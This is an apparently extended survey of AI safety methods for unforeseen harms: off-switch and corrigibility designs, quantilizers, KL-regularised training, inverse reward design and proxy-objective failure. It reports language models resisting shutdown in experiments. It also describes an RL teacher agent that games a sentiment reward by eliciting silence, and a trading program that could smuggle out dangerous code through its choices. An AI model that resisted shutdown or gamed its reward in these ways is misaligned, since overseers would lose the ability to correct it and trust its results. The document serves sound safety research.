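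This grouping covers every future, including those with vapour, without needing a list of possible harms, because each future either includes a shutdown at some particular time or includes none. Within each group, however, the robot still ranks futures by its ordinary utility function. It values solvent at 9 and water at 6, so it will use solvent until somebody stops it. The proposal protects the overseer's ability to intervene but doesn't specify when the overseer should do so.

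*Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method that works with any goal, whereas the off-switch game works only if the agent is trying to maximise the human's utility. The method meets four of the five criteria directly, and an extension addresses the criterion about new agents. Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can greatly reduce an AI system's performance, so it matters how common resistance to shutdown is.

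Evidence on whether language models accept shutdown is mixed. In an experiment discussed by Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 avoided it 2% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions, though an overseer facing an unforeseen harm may not have time to write clear ones.

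### The four questions

These methods mostly shift the problem of listing possible outcomes from the robot to the overseer. Some let the overseer stop a harm that the robot can't represent, but none reveals a harm that the overseer has also missed.

| Method | Set it uses | Who supplies the set | What happens to a missing harm | Signal of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Actions, observations and a definition of shutdown | Designer | It continues until someone presses the button | The button press |
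| Off-switch game | Possible values of one action | Designer, through the robot's initial beliefs | The robot asks first only if it has enough doubt | A veto, if the human knows of the harm |
| Partially observable version | States known to both players | Designer | Neither player takes it into account | None |
| One-round assistance | Possible human goals | Designer | The robot may become certain of a wrong goal | A move that fits no listed goal |
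| Ranked objectives | Waiting, the switch, statements, side effects and the task | Designer and training data | The robot asks, but the human may approve | A veto, if the human knows of the harm |
| Same-length comparison | Futures grouped by time of shutdown | The definition covers every future | It continues until shutdown, which the robot doesn't resist | The shutdown itself |

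## Staying close to trusted behaviour: quantilizers and later methods, from 2015

An overseer with an off switch can stop a harm only after somebody notices it. Another family of methods doesn't depend on anybody noticing. These methods start from a familiar way of acting that is safe enough on average, such as what human cleaners do, and limit how far the agent can depart from it.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design of this kind called the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer picks at random from a range of good actions that people might take anyway, instead of taking the single best action.

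### The definition and the bound

A quantilizer needs a utility function U, a *base distribution* D that gives every action a probability, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It then does the following:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility, from best to worst.
2. It goes down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to q. If the last action takes the total past q, it counts only the part that fits.
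3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability it counted for each.

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Q(a) is D(a)/q for every action above the cut-off, at most D(a)/q for the action at the cut-off, and zero for every action below it. Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q, so a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as the base to take any particular action. When q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base exactly. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base sometimes takes.

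Now let c(a) be any cost that U leaves out, provided it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base's. This completes the proof, which assumes nothing about c except that it isn't negative, so the designer doesn't have to know what the cost is or have imagined the harm behind it.

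Taylor also proved that a designer with the same information can't do better than a quantilizer. Suppose the designer wants a strategy whose hidden cost never exceeds 1/q times the base's, whatever that cost turns out to be. If the strategy took some action a more often than D(a)/q, the limit would fail if all the hidden cost lay in that action. Each action's probability is therefore capped at D(a)/q, and the designer gets the most utility by filling the caps from the top of the ranking down. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem matters more than the general idea of staying near a safe policy.

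### The robot and the human cleaners

Suppose the building's human cleaners, who also don't know about the vapour, use water on 70% of days, do nothing on 29% and use solvent on 1%. The hidden harm from using solvent is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the cleaners cause an average of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 a day.

With q = 0.1, the best-ranked tenth of the base contains all of the solvent (0.01) and some of the water (0.09), so the robot uses solvent on one day in ten. The expected hidden cost is 2.0, exactly the limit of 0.2/0.1.

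| Agent | Solvent | Water | Nothing | Value on the designer's list | Hidden cost | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the cleaners (q = 1) | 1% | 70% | 29% | 4.29 | 0.2 | 4.09 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 0% | 6.06 | 0.4 | 5.66 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 6.30 | 2.0 | 4.30 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.00 | 20.0 | −11.00 |

The designer can see only the values on the list, which keep rising as q falls. The real value rises and then drops, and below a q of about 0.03 the robot does worse than if it left the room dirty. The method doesn't show the designer where the turning point is. It also gives no sign that an outcome is missing, so the robot will keep using solvent one day in ten for as long as it runs.

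### What the guarantee needs from the base

The base's average harm has to be tolerable even after the agent multiplies it. If the cleaners' habits led to one death every million days, a 0.001-quantilizer might cause one every thousand days.

The hidden effects also have to be mostly harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into the reward the designer wrote down and an implicit reward that the designer left out. Suppose that the implicit reward is never above c, and that it averages at least −k under the base. The quantilizer's average implicit reward is then at least

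−k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

With c = 0 this is Taylor's bound. As c grows, the guarantee weakens, because unlisted benefits can offset unlisted harms in the base's average. Suppose water also reduces mould next door, an unlisted benefit of 5, and solvent's unlisted harm is 300 instead of 20. The cleaners' unlisted effects now average 0.70 × 5 − 0.01 × 300 = +0.5 a day, so their habits look harmless. The 0.1-quantilizer's unlisted effects average 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 300 = −25.5 a day.

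Carey proves that if unlisted effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. If the harms have a limit but the benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain maximisation, depending on the numbers. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* suggests that the case without limits is the right model for a fully general autonomous agent, because even ordinary actions can have large and distant consequences. The post leaves open how many real tasks satisfy Taylor's assumption. A cleaning robot's tasks might, but those of an agent that runs a company seem less likely to.

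### New actions, new settings and repeated choices

Suppose a new fogging machine is worth 12 on the designer's list but does hidden harm of 1,000. The cleaners have never used one, so its base probability is zero and the robot never uses it, which protects the neighbours. But if none of the cleaners ever thought of closing the vent before using solvent, the robot will never do that either, even though it would be safe and worth 9.

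The designer could add fogging to the base by hand, moving a probability of 0.01 from doing nothing to fogging. The base's hidden cost then rises from 0.2 to 10.2, and the 0.1-quantilizer's to 102. The inequality still holds, but the base's hidden cost no longer comes from anybody's experience. A new action can also have the same name as an old one. If "use solvent" in the cleaners' record always meant a capful, the record doesn't show what happens when a robot pours out a litre.

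A change of setting has a similar effect. In a building where the shared vent is always open, solvent costs the neighbours 100 every time, so the 0.1-quantilizer's hidden cost is 10 a day and its real value is 6.3 − 10 = −3.7. Human cleaners might have noticed the smell and switched to water, but a fixed distribution doesn't change. The designer could use a base distribution that depends on the situation, but then somebody has to know what the cleaners would do in situations they have never faced.

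MIRI also acknowledges that repeated choices are a weakness, because the limit of 1/q applies only to a single choice. Suppose the vapour is harmless unless someone uses solvent three days running. If the cleaners choose independently each day, the chance that they use solvent on any given three days is one in a million (0.01³). For a robot that quantilizes each day separately, the chance is one in a thousand (0.1³). Over n choices, the robot's chance can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times the cleaners' chance.

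In a more sinister example from Taylor, a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share. Its base is a coin flip, so no single decision can be more than twice as likely as under the base. But another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and runs the resulting file after a million of them, so the trades could encode a dangerous program.

The robot could quantilize a whole year's plan, and the tenfold limit would then cover the year. But it would hardly optimise at all, because the cleaners' good and bad luck mostly cancels out over 365 independent days. Even the best tenth of their possible years averages only about 4.5 a day on the designer's list, compared with 4.29 for a typical year and 6.3 for daily quantilizing.

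Daily quantilizing is fine if the hidden cost adds up from day to day, because multiplying each day's cost by ten multiplies the total by ten. Another version handles a known Markov decision process whose hidden cost is a sum of penalties on states. It trades reward against the largest ratio between how often the agent visits a state and how often the base does. Finding the best policy takes polynomial time. This version covers the harm from three solvent days in a row only if the states record what happened on the previous two days.

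### Three tests with flawed objectives

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which maximising the stated objective goes wrong. A car between two hills scored points for being far to the right, and the maximizer parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. A hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and the maximizer fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, which Carey supposed the designer didn't want.

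The quantilizers learned to imitate the best-scoring part of a set of human recordings, with 901 recordings for the car, 3,835 for the hopper and 380 for pinball. They beat the maximizers on the true objective in all three tasks. However, they clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings only on the hopper, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks. Carey overstates these results by writing in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines. The theory doesn't predict the pattern either, since only pinball met the conditions of the guarantee. This may be partly because the quantilizers were approximations, trained on a limited number of recordings rather than on the base distribution itself.

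### Is it just a weak maximizer?

An early objection is that a quantilizer is like a maximizer with very few bits of output, so if restricting an AI's output isn't a satisfactory way to control it, quantilizing isn't either. In a list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in every 1/q is in the best fraction q. A maximizer could therefore do roughly as well as the quantilizer by giving the position of a good strategy in the list, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits. By this measure, a 0.1-quantilizer is like a maximizer with about 3.3 bits of output, and a one-in-a-million quantilizer is like one with about 20.

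The argument seems right, but only for a base of random strategies in which those with short descriptions are common. Random motor commands mostly make a humanoid robot twitch on the floor, so q has to be tiny before the robot does anything useful, and a q that small could also select a dangerous plan. But suppose the base is a group of people who steer the robot by remote control and manage to make coffee half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer then picks at random from the best quarter of what these people do, which amounts to two bits of selection. It makes better coffee than they do on average, and its safety comes from the base, with very little coming from the randomness.

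Another objection is that an agent content with "good enough" might build a maximizer, because doing so is very effective. MIRI replies that building a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the people in the base would build one once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in a hundred thousand. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers among other decision rules, but with a uniform base, which makes seizing control of a building as likely as mopping it. Its conclusion needn't hold for a base of trusted human behaviour.

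LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The obvious way to build one is to draw many actions from the base distribution and rank them, which takes a lot of computation when q is very small.

A similar method, *best-of-N* sampling, is already used with language models. A model produces N answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. An answer can be picked only if it is among the N, and the probability of that is at most N × D(a), so the expected hidden cost is at most N times the base's. With N = 10, the cleaning robot would use solvent on 9.6% of days, almost the same as with the 0.1-quantilizer.

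Best-of-N has the same weakness when N is large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) observes that best-of-N exploits errors in the score if the score is accurate only for typical answers, and proposes lowering the scores of answers that look atypical. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that choose among 75 candidate actions. A robot that took the first candidate completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time. Choosing at random with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring candidate, raised that rate by 8 to 9 percentage points. The paper calls this a modest mitigation, and no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and success under every kind of scoring error.

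### Penalising divergence from a base model

A designer might instead subtract a penalty for unusual actions from the reward. Carey warns that this gives no protection if the agent still chooses the single best action. Suppose the robot scores each action as U(a) + λ ln D(a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, solvent scores 4.4 and water 5.6, so the robot always uses water. Lowering λ to 0.5 raises the scores to 6.7 for solvent and 5.8 for water, so the robot uses solvent every day, for a real value of −11.

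When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, the usual penalty compares whole distributions instead. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of a policy π from the base is

KL(π‖D) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/D(a)),

in units called nats. It is zero if the two are identical. A robot that always uses solvent is 4.6 nats from the cleaners, and the 0.1-quantilizer is 0.46 nats from them. If training maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to D(a) × e^(U(a)/β). With β = 3 the robot uses solvent on 3.5% of days, for a real value of about 5.1, and with β = 1 it does so on 22% of days, for about 2.2.

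As with a quantilizer, the policy never takes an action that the base never takes, and nobody has to identify the harm in advance. Rare actions are less tightly limited. A quantilizer's divergence from the base is at most ln(1/q), but a policy with a divergence budget of b nats can take an action with base probability e^(−b) every time. A budget of ten nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the base does about once in 22,000 times.

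### When the base is only a prediction

For language models, the base is normally another model trained to predict what people write. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that a system can stay close to a prediction of what trusted people would do and still act unlike them.

Suppose the cleaners never use solvent when the vent is open, but a model of them gives it a 1% chance. The model is still a good predictor, only 0.01 nats from the truth. A robot that copies the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the cleaners, because the robot sometimes uses solvent when the vent is open and they never do.

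A reward-seeking agent can make this much worse, for reasons that Cohen and colleagues set out in four steps:

1. In a novel situation, a careful predictor can't rule out actions that the trusted people would in fact never take, so it gives them some probability.
2. The agent can pick out these actions and make them likely.
3. Policies that get nearly the maximum reward tend to have short descriptions, such as "do whatever raises the reward".
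4. A predictor that prefers simple explanations is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour.

Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable account of how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each account has a variant in which people behave the same way until some event E, then pursue the reward. Until E happens, both predict the data equally well, so the evidence cannot distinguish them. The variant's program is longer only by the bits needed to describe E, the reward function and a search procedure. If that comes to 30 bits, the variant keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight. The agent can wait for E and then seek reward near-optimally, with a total divergence from the predictor of about 21 nats, however long it continues. For the cleaning robot, E might be the first day the vent is open.

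More training data barely helps. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They don't attribute the problem to the choice of KL. A limit on *total variation distance*, which measures how much probability has moved, is worse even when the base is the trusted people themselves. With a limit of 0.1, the robot could switch from doing nothing to using solvent on a tenth of its days, even if the cleaners had never used solvent.

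### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Real language models aren't ideal predictors, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher in a written conversation and the language model Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward for more positive replies from the student, as measured by an automatic sentiment score from 0 to 1. Mixtral was also the base, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments). This limit was stricter than the usual penalty per token, which in their attempts either was outweighed by the reward or stopped the agent from learning anything.

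With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a conversation can fit a great many empty replies. The agent used most of its 20 nats at the start to establish the silence. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so continuing used almost no nats. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it followed the same plan less consistently.

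GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond with silence to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you", and conclude that the agent differed much more from human teachers than from the model of them. They are probably right, although Mixtral learned from text of all kinds, and garbled transcripts with missing lines may be more common than silent teachers. The experiment tests the first two steps of the argument and part of the fourth, but not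 the third, because silence is a simple policy for reasons unrelated to its high reward. It was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues instead use a more cautious base. The imitator keeps every model of the trusted person that is still reasonably credible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks for help.

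Suppose three models of the cleaners remain credible on the first day with the vent open:

| | Solvent | Water | Nothing | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.29 | – |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | – |
| Ordinary average | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.31 | – |
| Cautious imitator | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

An agent that stays close to the ordinary average can raise the probability of using solvent above 0.02, but one that stays within a finite divergence of the cautious imitator can't use solvent at all. If the true model is among the credible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the real person would, so an agent close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. The requests for help become rare over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

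This still assumes realizability, but for people's behaviour rather than the world's dangers. The designer needs a model of when cleaners use solvent, but not of what solvent does. The person who answers the request for help may not know about the vapour. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute the imitator, so they couldn't test it. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend replacing it with a handful of ordinary models, which might all miss the same thing. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass people.

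Later proposals also address novelty. In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader suggests applying the penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to single tokens, because a teacher's silence looks strange in a summary even when each token looks normal. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* has no such penalty and relies instead on pessimism about unfamiliar situations.

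Commercial practice has moved towards weaker penalties. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used KL regularisation. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, used a β of only 0.001, and that DAPO, a popular training method, dropped the penalty. Huang and colleagues also trained a mathematics model past the point where its scores on new problems began to fall. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the fall, and a β of 1 prevented it by stopping the model from improving.

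They attribute this to the divergence, which penalises a model for doing what the base rarely does, but hardly at all for abandoning things the base often does. For example, a robot that used water every day would be only 0.36 nats from the cleaners. They counter this by mixing correct answers from the base model into the training. In mathematics a program can check which answers are correct, but no such check exists for a harm that is missing from the list.

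## Inferring goals when the relevant features were left out, from 2016

Robots can also learn from people's choices. If the human cleaners avoid solvent because they have noticed what its vapour does, their behaviour contains information the designer lacks. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Several alignment proposals since 2016 have relied on it, including the family of cooperative games that contains the off-switch game.

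Most versions have three parts:

1. A list of *features*, which are measurable aspects of a situation that somebody might care about.
2. An unknown weight for each feature. The reward for an action is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its weight.
3. A model of how people choose. The usual one gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × reward), where β is a measure of how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random.

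The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of weights and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches.

### A robot with no feature for air

Suppose the cleaning robot's only features are speed and shine, and solvent scores one point more than water on each. A cleaner who knows about the vapour uses water three days in a row. The robot considers three explanations, with β = 1:

| What the cleaner wants | Weight on speed | Weight on shine | Chance of choosing water | Probability before | Probability after three days |
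|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both speed and shine | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Speed but not shine | 1 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Shine but not speed | −2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

The cleaner likes both speed and shine, but the robot now gives this a probability of only 4%. It has no feature for air, so it can explain the cleaner's choices only by supposing that the cleaner dislikes fast work or shiny floors. Watching for more days makes the robot more certain of this wrong explanation.

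The mistake does no harm while the robot chooses between water and solvent, because it copies the cleaner and uses water. But the robot will apply the same weights to other choices, so it will prefer a wax that is slower and duller than water, even if the wax gives off twice as much vapour as solvent. A robot with a third feature for vapour could give that feature a weight of −5, which would explain the cleaner's choice of water better than any row of the table.

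### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function instead of demonstrating the task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats that function as evidence about what the designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive through some.

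The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that would produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Let w be the true weights and w̃ the weights the designer wrote. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals the robot would produce by following w̃ in that training environment. Then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here w·φ̃ is the true value of the robot's behaviour in training, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written. The fraction is therefore the probability that a designer who wanted w would write w̃.

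If the training environment has no lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect any of these terms. The robot's beliefs about that weight stay as they were at the start, so it remains uncertain whether lava is good or bad.

Suppose the cleaning robot has a feature for vapour reaching the neighbours, and the designer tested the robot in a building without neighbours. The robot starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of three possible weights on this feature, −100, 0 and +100, and the test doesn't change these probabilities. The robot then moves to the usual building, where using solvent has a 0.2 probability of exposing the neighbours to vapour. Using solvent there is worth −11, 9 or 29, depending on the weight.

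These values average 9, the figure in the designer's original table, so a robot that maximises expected reward still uses solvent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add a cautious planner. It draws several sets of weights from the robot's beliefs and picks the plan with the best worst case. Solvent's worst case is −11 and water is worth 6 in every case, so the robot uses water. (Worst cases depend on where each reward scale has its zero. In their trials, the best results came from setting the average behaviour in training to zero.)

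### What the lava experiments assumed

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They counted the runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell.

In the two simplest tests, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain. In the first, lava was new. In the second, two sensors that had always agreed gave different readings for lava, one indicating the target and the other grass. With the new method, the robot reliably avoided the lava in both tests.

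But the robot had an indicator for lava, even though the designer had never thought of that terrain. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic. In two harder tests, they removed the indicator and instead gave the robot 50 numbers for each cell, with a different distribution for each terrain. In one test, the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using examples of the familiar terrains, and the robot avoided lava about as well as before. In the other, the designer first trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target. Every method then did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

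The designer therefore doesn't need to name the hazard, but the robot's readings have to change when it is present. A cleaning robot without an air sensor gets the same readings whether or not vapour is drifting next door, so nothing looks unfamiliar. The method also requires the true reward to be close to some weighted sum of the readings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it to fail if, for example, the robot receives each terrain only as red, green and blue values.

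A hazard that was present in training but went unnoticed causes a different problem. Suppose the test building did have neighbours, and the vapour reached them without the designer knowing. The robot wrongly assumes that the designer knew, and infers that a designer who minded would have written a different reward function. If the designer could have written only two reward functions, one leading to solvent and the other to water, then with β = 1 the probability of writing the first is 0.95 if vapour doesn't matter and about 4 in 100 million if it carries a penalty of 100. The robot therefore becomes almost certain that the vapour is harmless.

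The cautious planner also avoids unfamiliar outcomes that would be good, such as the researchers' example of a giant pot of gold, which is as unfamiliar to the robot as lava. They recommend that the robot ask the designer about such cases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea, but its method still needs a prior over a given space of possible true rewards.

### Contracts with gaps

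*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing a reward function to writing a contract, such as one between an employer and an employee. A *complete contingent contract* would specify the payment for every action in every state of the world, and economists have long accepted that people can rarely write one. Even an agreement that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

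Only some gaps in contracts come from unawareness. The parties may also know about a possibility but find it too expensive to write down or too hard to prove in court. Sometimes they leave a gap deliberately because they expect to renegotiate or let a judge decide once more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in reward design for each of these causes and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

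A lesson from economics is that strong incentives for measurable work draw effort away from everything else, which is why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary instead of paying by test scores. For the same reason, a designer who suspects that the list of features is incomplete could weaken the robot's reward for speed, even without knowing what is missing.

The main lesson, though, is that two parties can sign an incomplete contract because they expect courts and shared norms to fill the gaps sensibly. Suppose somebody hires a mover to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover walks around the vase. Courts and shared norms add *implied terms* to the contract, so a mover who broke the vase would expect to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed.

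Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn. They don't propose building in a fixed set of norms, because the right answer varies too much. People may not care about the vase if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, unless the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will slow their recovery.

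This could cover harms that nobody has listed. "Don't make the neighbours ill" is a norm in any building, and it applies to solvent vapour even if nobody has ever mentioned vapour. But norms supply only the judgement that illness is bad. A human cleaner who didn't know that the vapour travels would follow the norm as they understood it and still use solvent. A court might award damages, and its ruling would warn other employers, but only after somebody had fallen ill.

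### How much an incomplete objective can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when a gap in the objective leads to a small loss and when to an unlimited one. Their model has these parts:

- The world has L attributes that people value. A state s gives the level of each.
- People's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. This represents limited resources, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.
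- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.
- The robot's proxy reward rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest.

The robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy as high as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute must be at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed one.

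In a simple case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use, there are four attributes, utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of two of them. If the floors are zero, the robot's progress might look like this:

| Stage | Each listed attribute | Each unlisted attribute | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Best for people | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
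| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot helps at first because the listed attributes start out scarce. It then passes the best point and leaves people worse off than when it started, while its own score rises throughout. People lose about 30% of the best possible utility, which is bad but limited, because the unlisted attributes can't fall below zero.

The main theorem's condition for an unlimited loss is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, then for every u, every incomplete proxy and every unlisted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that the robot eventually brings utility down to u or less. If the condition fails,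 there is some proxy that a robot can maximise without this happening.

The proof that compactness leads to ruin has four steps:

1. Among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that it exists.
2. Starting from that state, the robot can lower an unlisted attribute a little and raise a listed one a little, as long as the floor is low enough. This increases the proxy score.
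3. The highest feasible proxy score is therefore above anything available in a state worth u or more.
4. A robot that keeps approaching the highest score must eventually leave those states.

A smaller example shows how much can be lost for a small gain. Let x be the shine of the floors and y the quality of the air next door, with utility x + y and the constraint eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. Utility is highest, at 0, when x = y = 0. A robot that maximises only shine lowers y as far as possible, but it can never raise x above about 0.69. If the lowest possible air quality is −10, utility ends at about −9.3, and if it is −1,000, utility ends at about −999.3.

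If the constraint were x + y ≤ 0 instead, each unit of shine gained would reduce air quality by one unit. Utility would stay at zero however long the robot continued, and the compactness condition would fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect ruin when further gains in an attribute become less valuable or require larger losses in other attributes, which is common in practice.

Adding more attributes to the proxy doesn't remove the danger if it still omits one that can fall very low. Limiting how far that attribute can fall does help, since a robot that can carry only a capful of solvent can do only limited damage to the air, whatever its objective.

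### Remedies, and what people have to notice

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider three remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every unlisted attribute unchanged. Any increase in a suitable proxy then also increases utility. People don't have to notice anything, but the robot has to leave alone an unknown and probably large set of things, as impact penalties are meant to ensure.

The second is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This achieves nothing against the worst possible robot, which could ruin an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one between two revisions. The safest choice with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. The researchers therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from an unlisted attribute goes to a listed one. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from devoting slightly more resources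 to it. If people list the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, small changes by the robot are certain to help.

In the table above, the two listed attributes start with a sensitivity of 0.25 and the two unlisted ones with 0.07, so the list is right at first. At the best point, all four have a sensitivity of 0.1, and somebody has to stop the robot there. People must therefore keep track of every attribute, including the unlisted ones. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for them to react, and must not resist their revisions.

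The third remedy combines the other two. In each round, people list the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant. This leads to the best possible state, but it needs both a robot that can avoid side effects and people who can rank all L attributes.

The people in this model already know everything they value but can't fit it all into the proxy. A designer who has never heard of solvent vapour is worse off, because an attribute nobody has thought of can't appear in the ranking. Revision would start to help only after someone complained.

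### Detecting that a feature is missing

A robot might notice the gap itself if people's choices made no sense to it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate β, the person's apparent reliability, along with the weights. If every set of weights fits best with a low β, either the person is choosing almost at random or the list lacks a feature, and the robot raises a flag. (Doubling the weights and halving β gives the same predictions, so the method fixes the overall size of the weights.)

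The cleaner who always uses water wouldn't trigger the flag, because a dislike of shine explains that choice well. A cleaner who uses water only when the shared vent is open, which happens one day in five, wouldn't trigger it either. To the robot, this cleaner looks like someone who likes speed and shine and occasionally makes a mistake. If the vent were open half the time, the cleaner's choices would look random, and the robot would have reason to suspect a missing feature.

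Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal for which the robot had no feature, it correctly had low confidence in every set of weights.

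When the people stood somewhere else, however, some of the paths that avoided them also avoided the laptop. From these paths, the robot confidently inferred that people cared about the laptop, the same kind of mistake the cleaning robot made about shine. False alarms are also possible. People trying to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's model predicted that they would lower it immediately, so single demonstrations looked unreliable.

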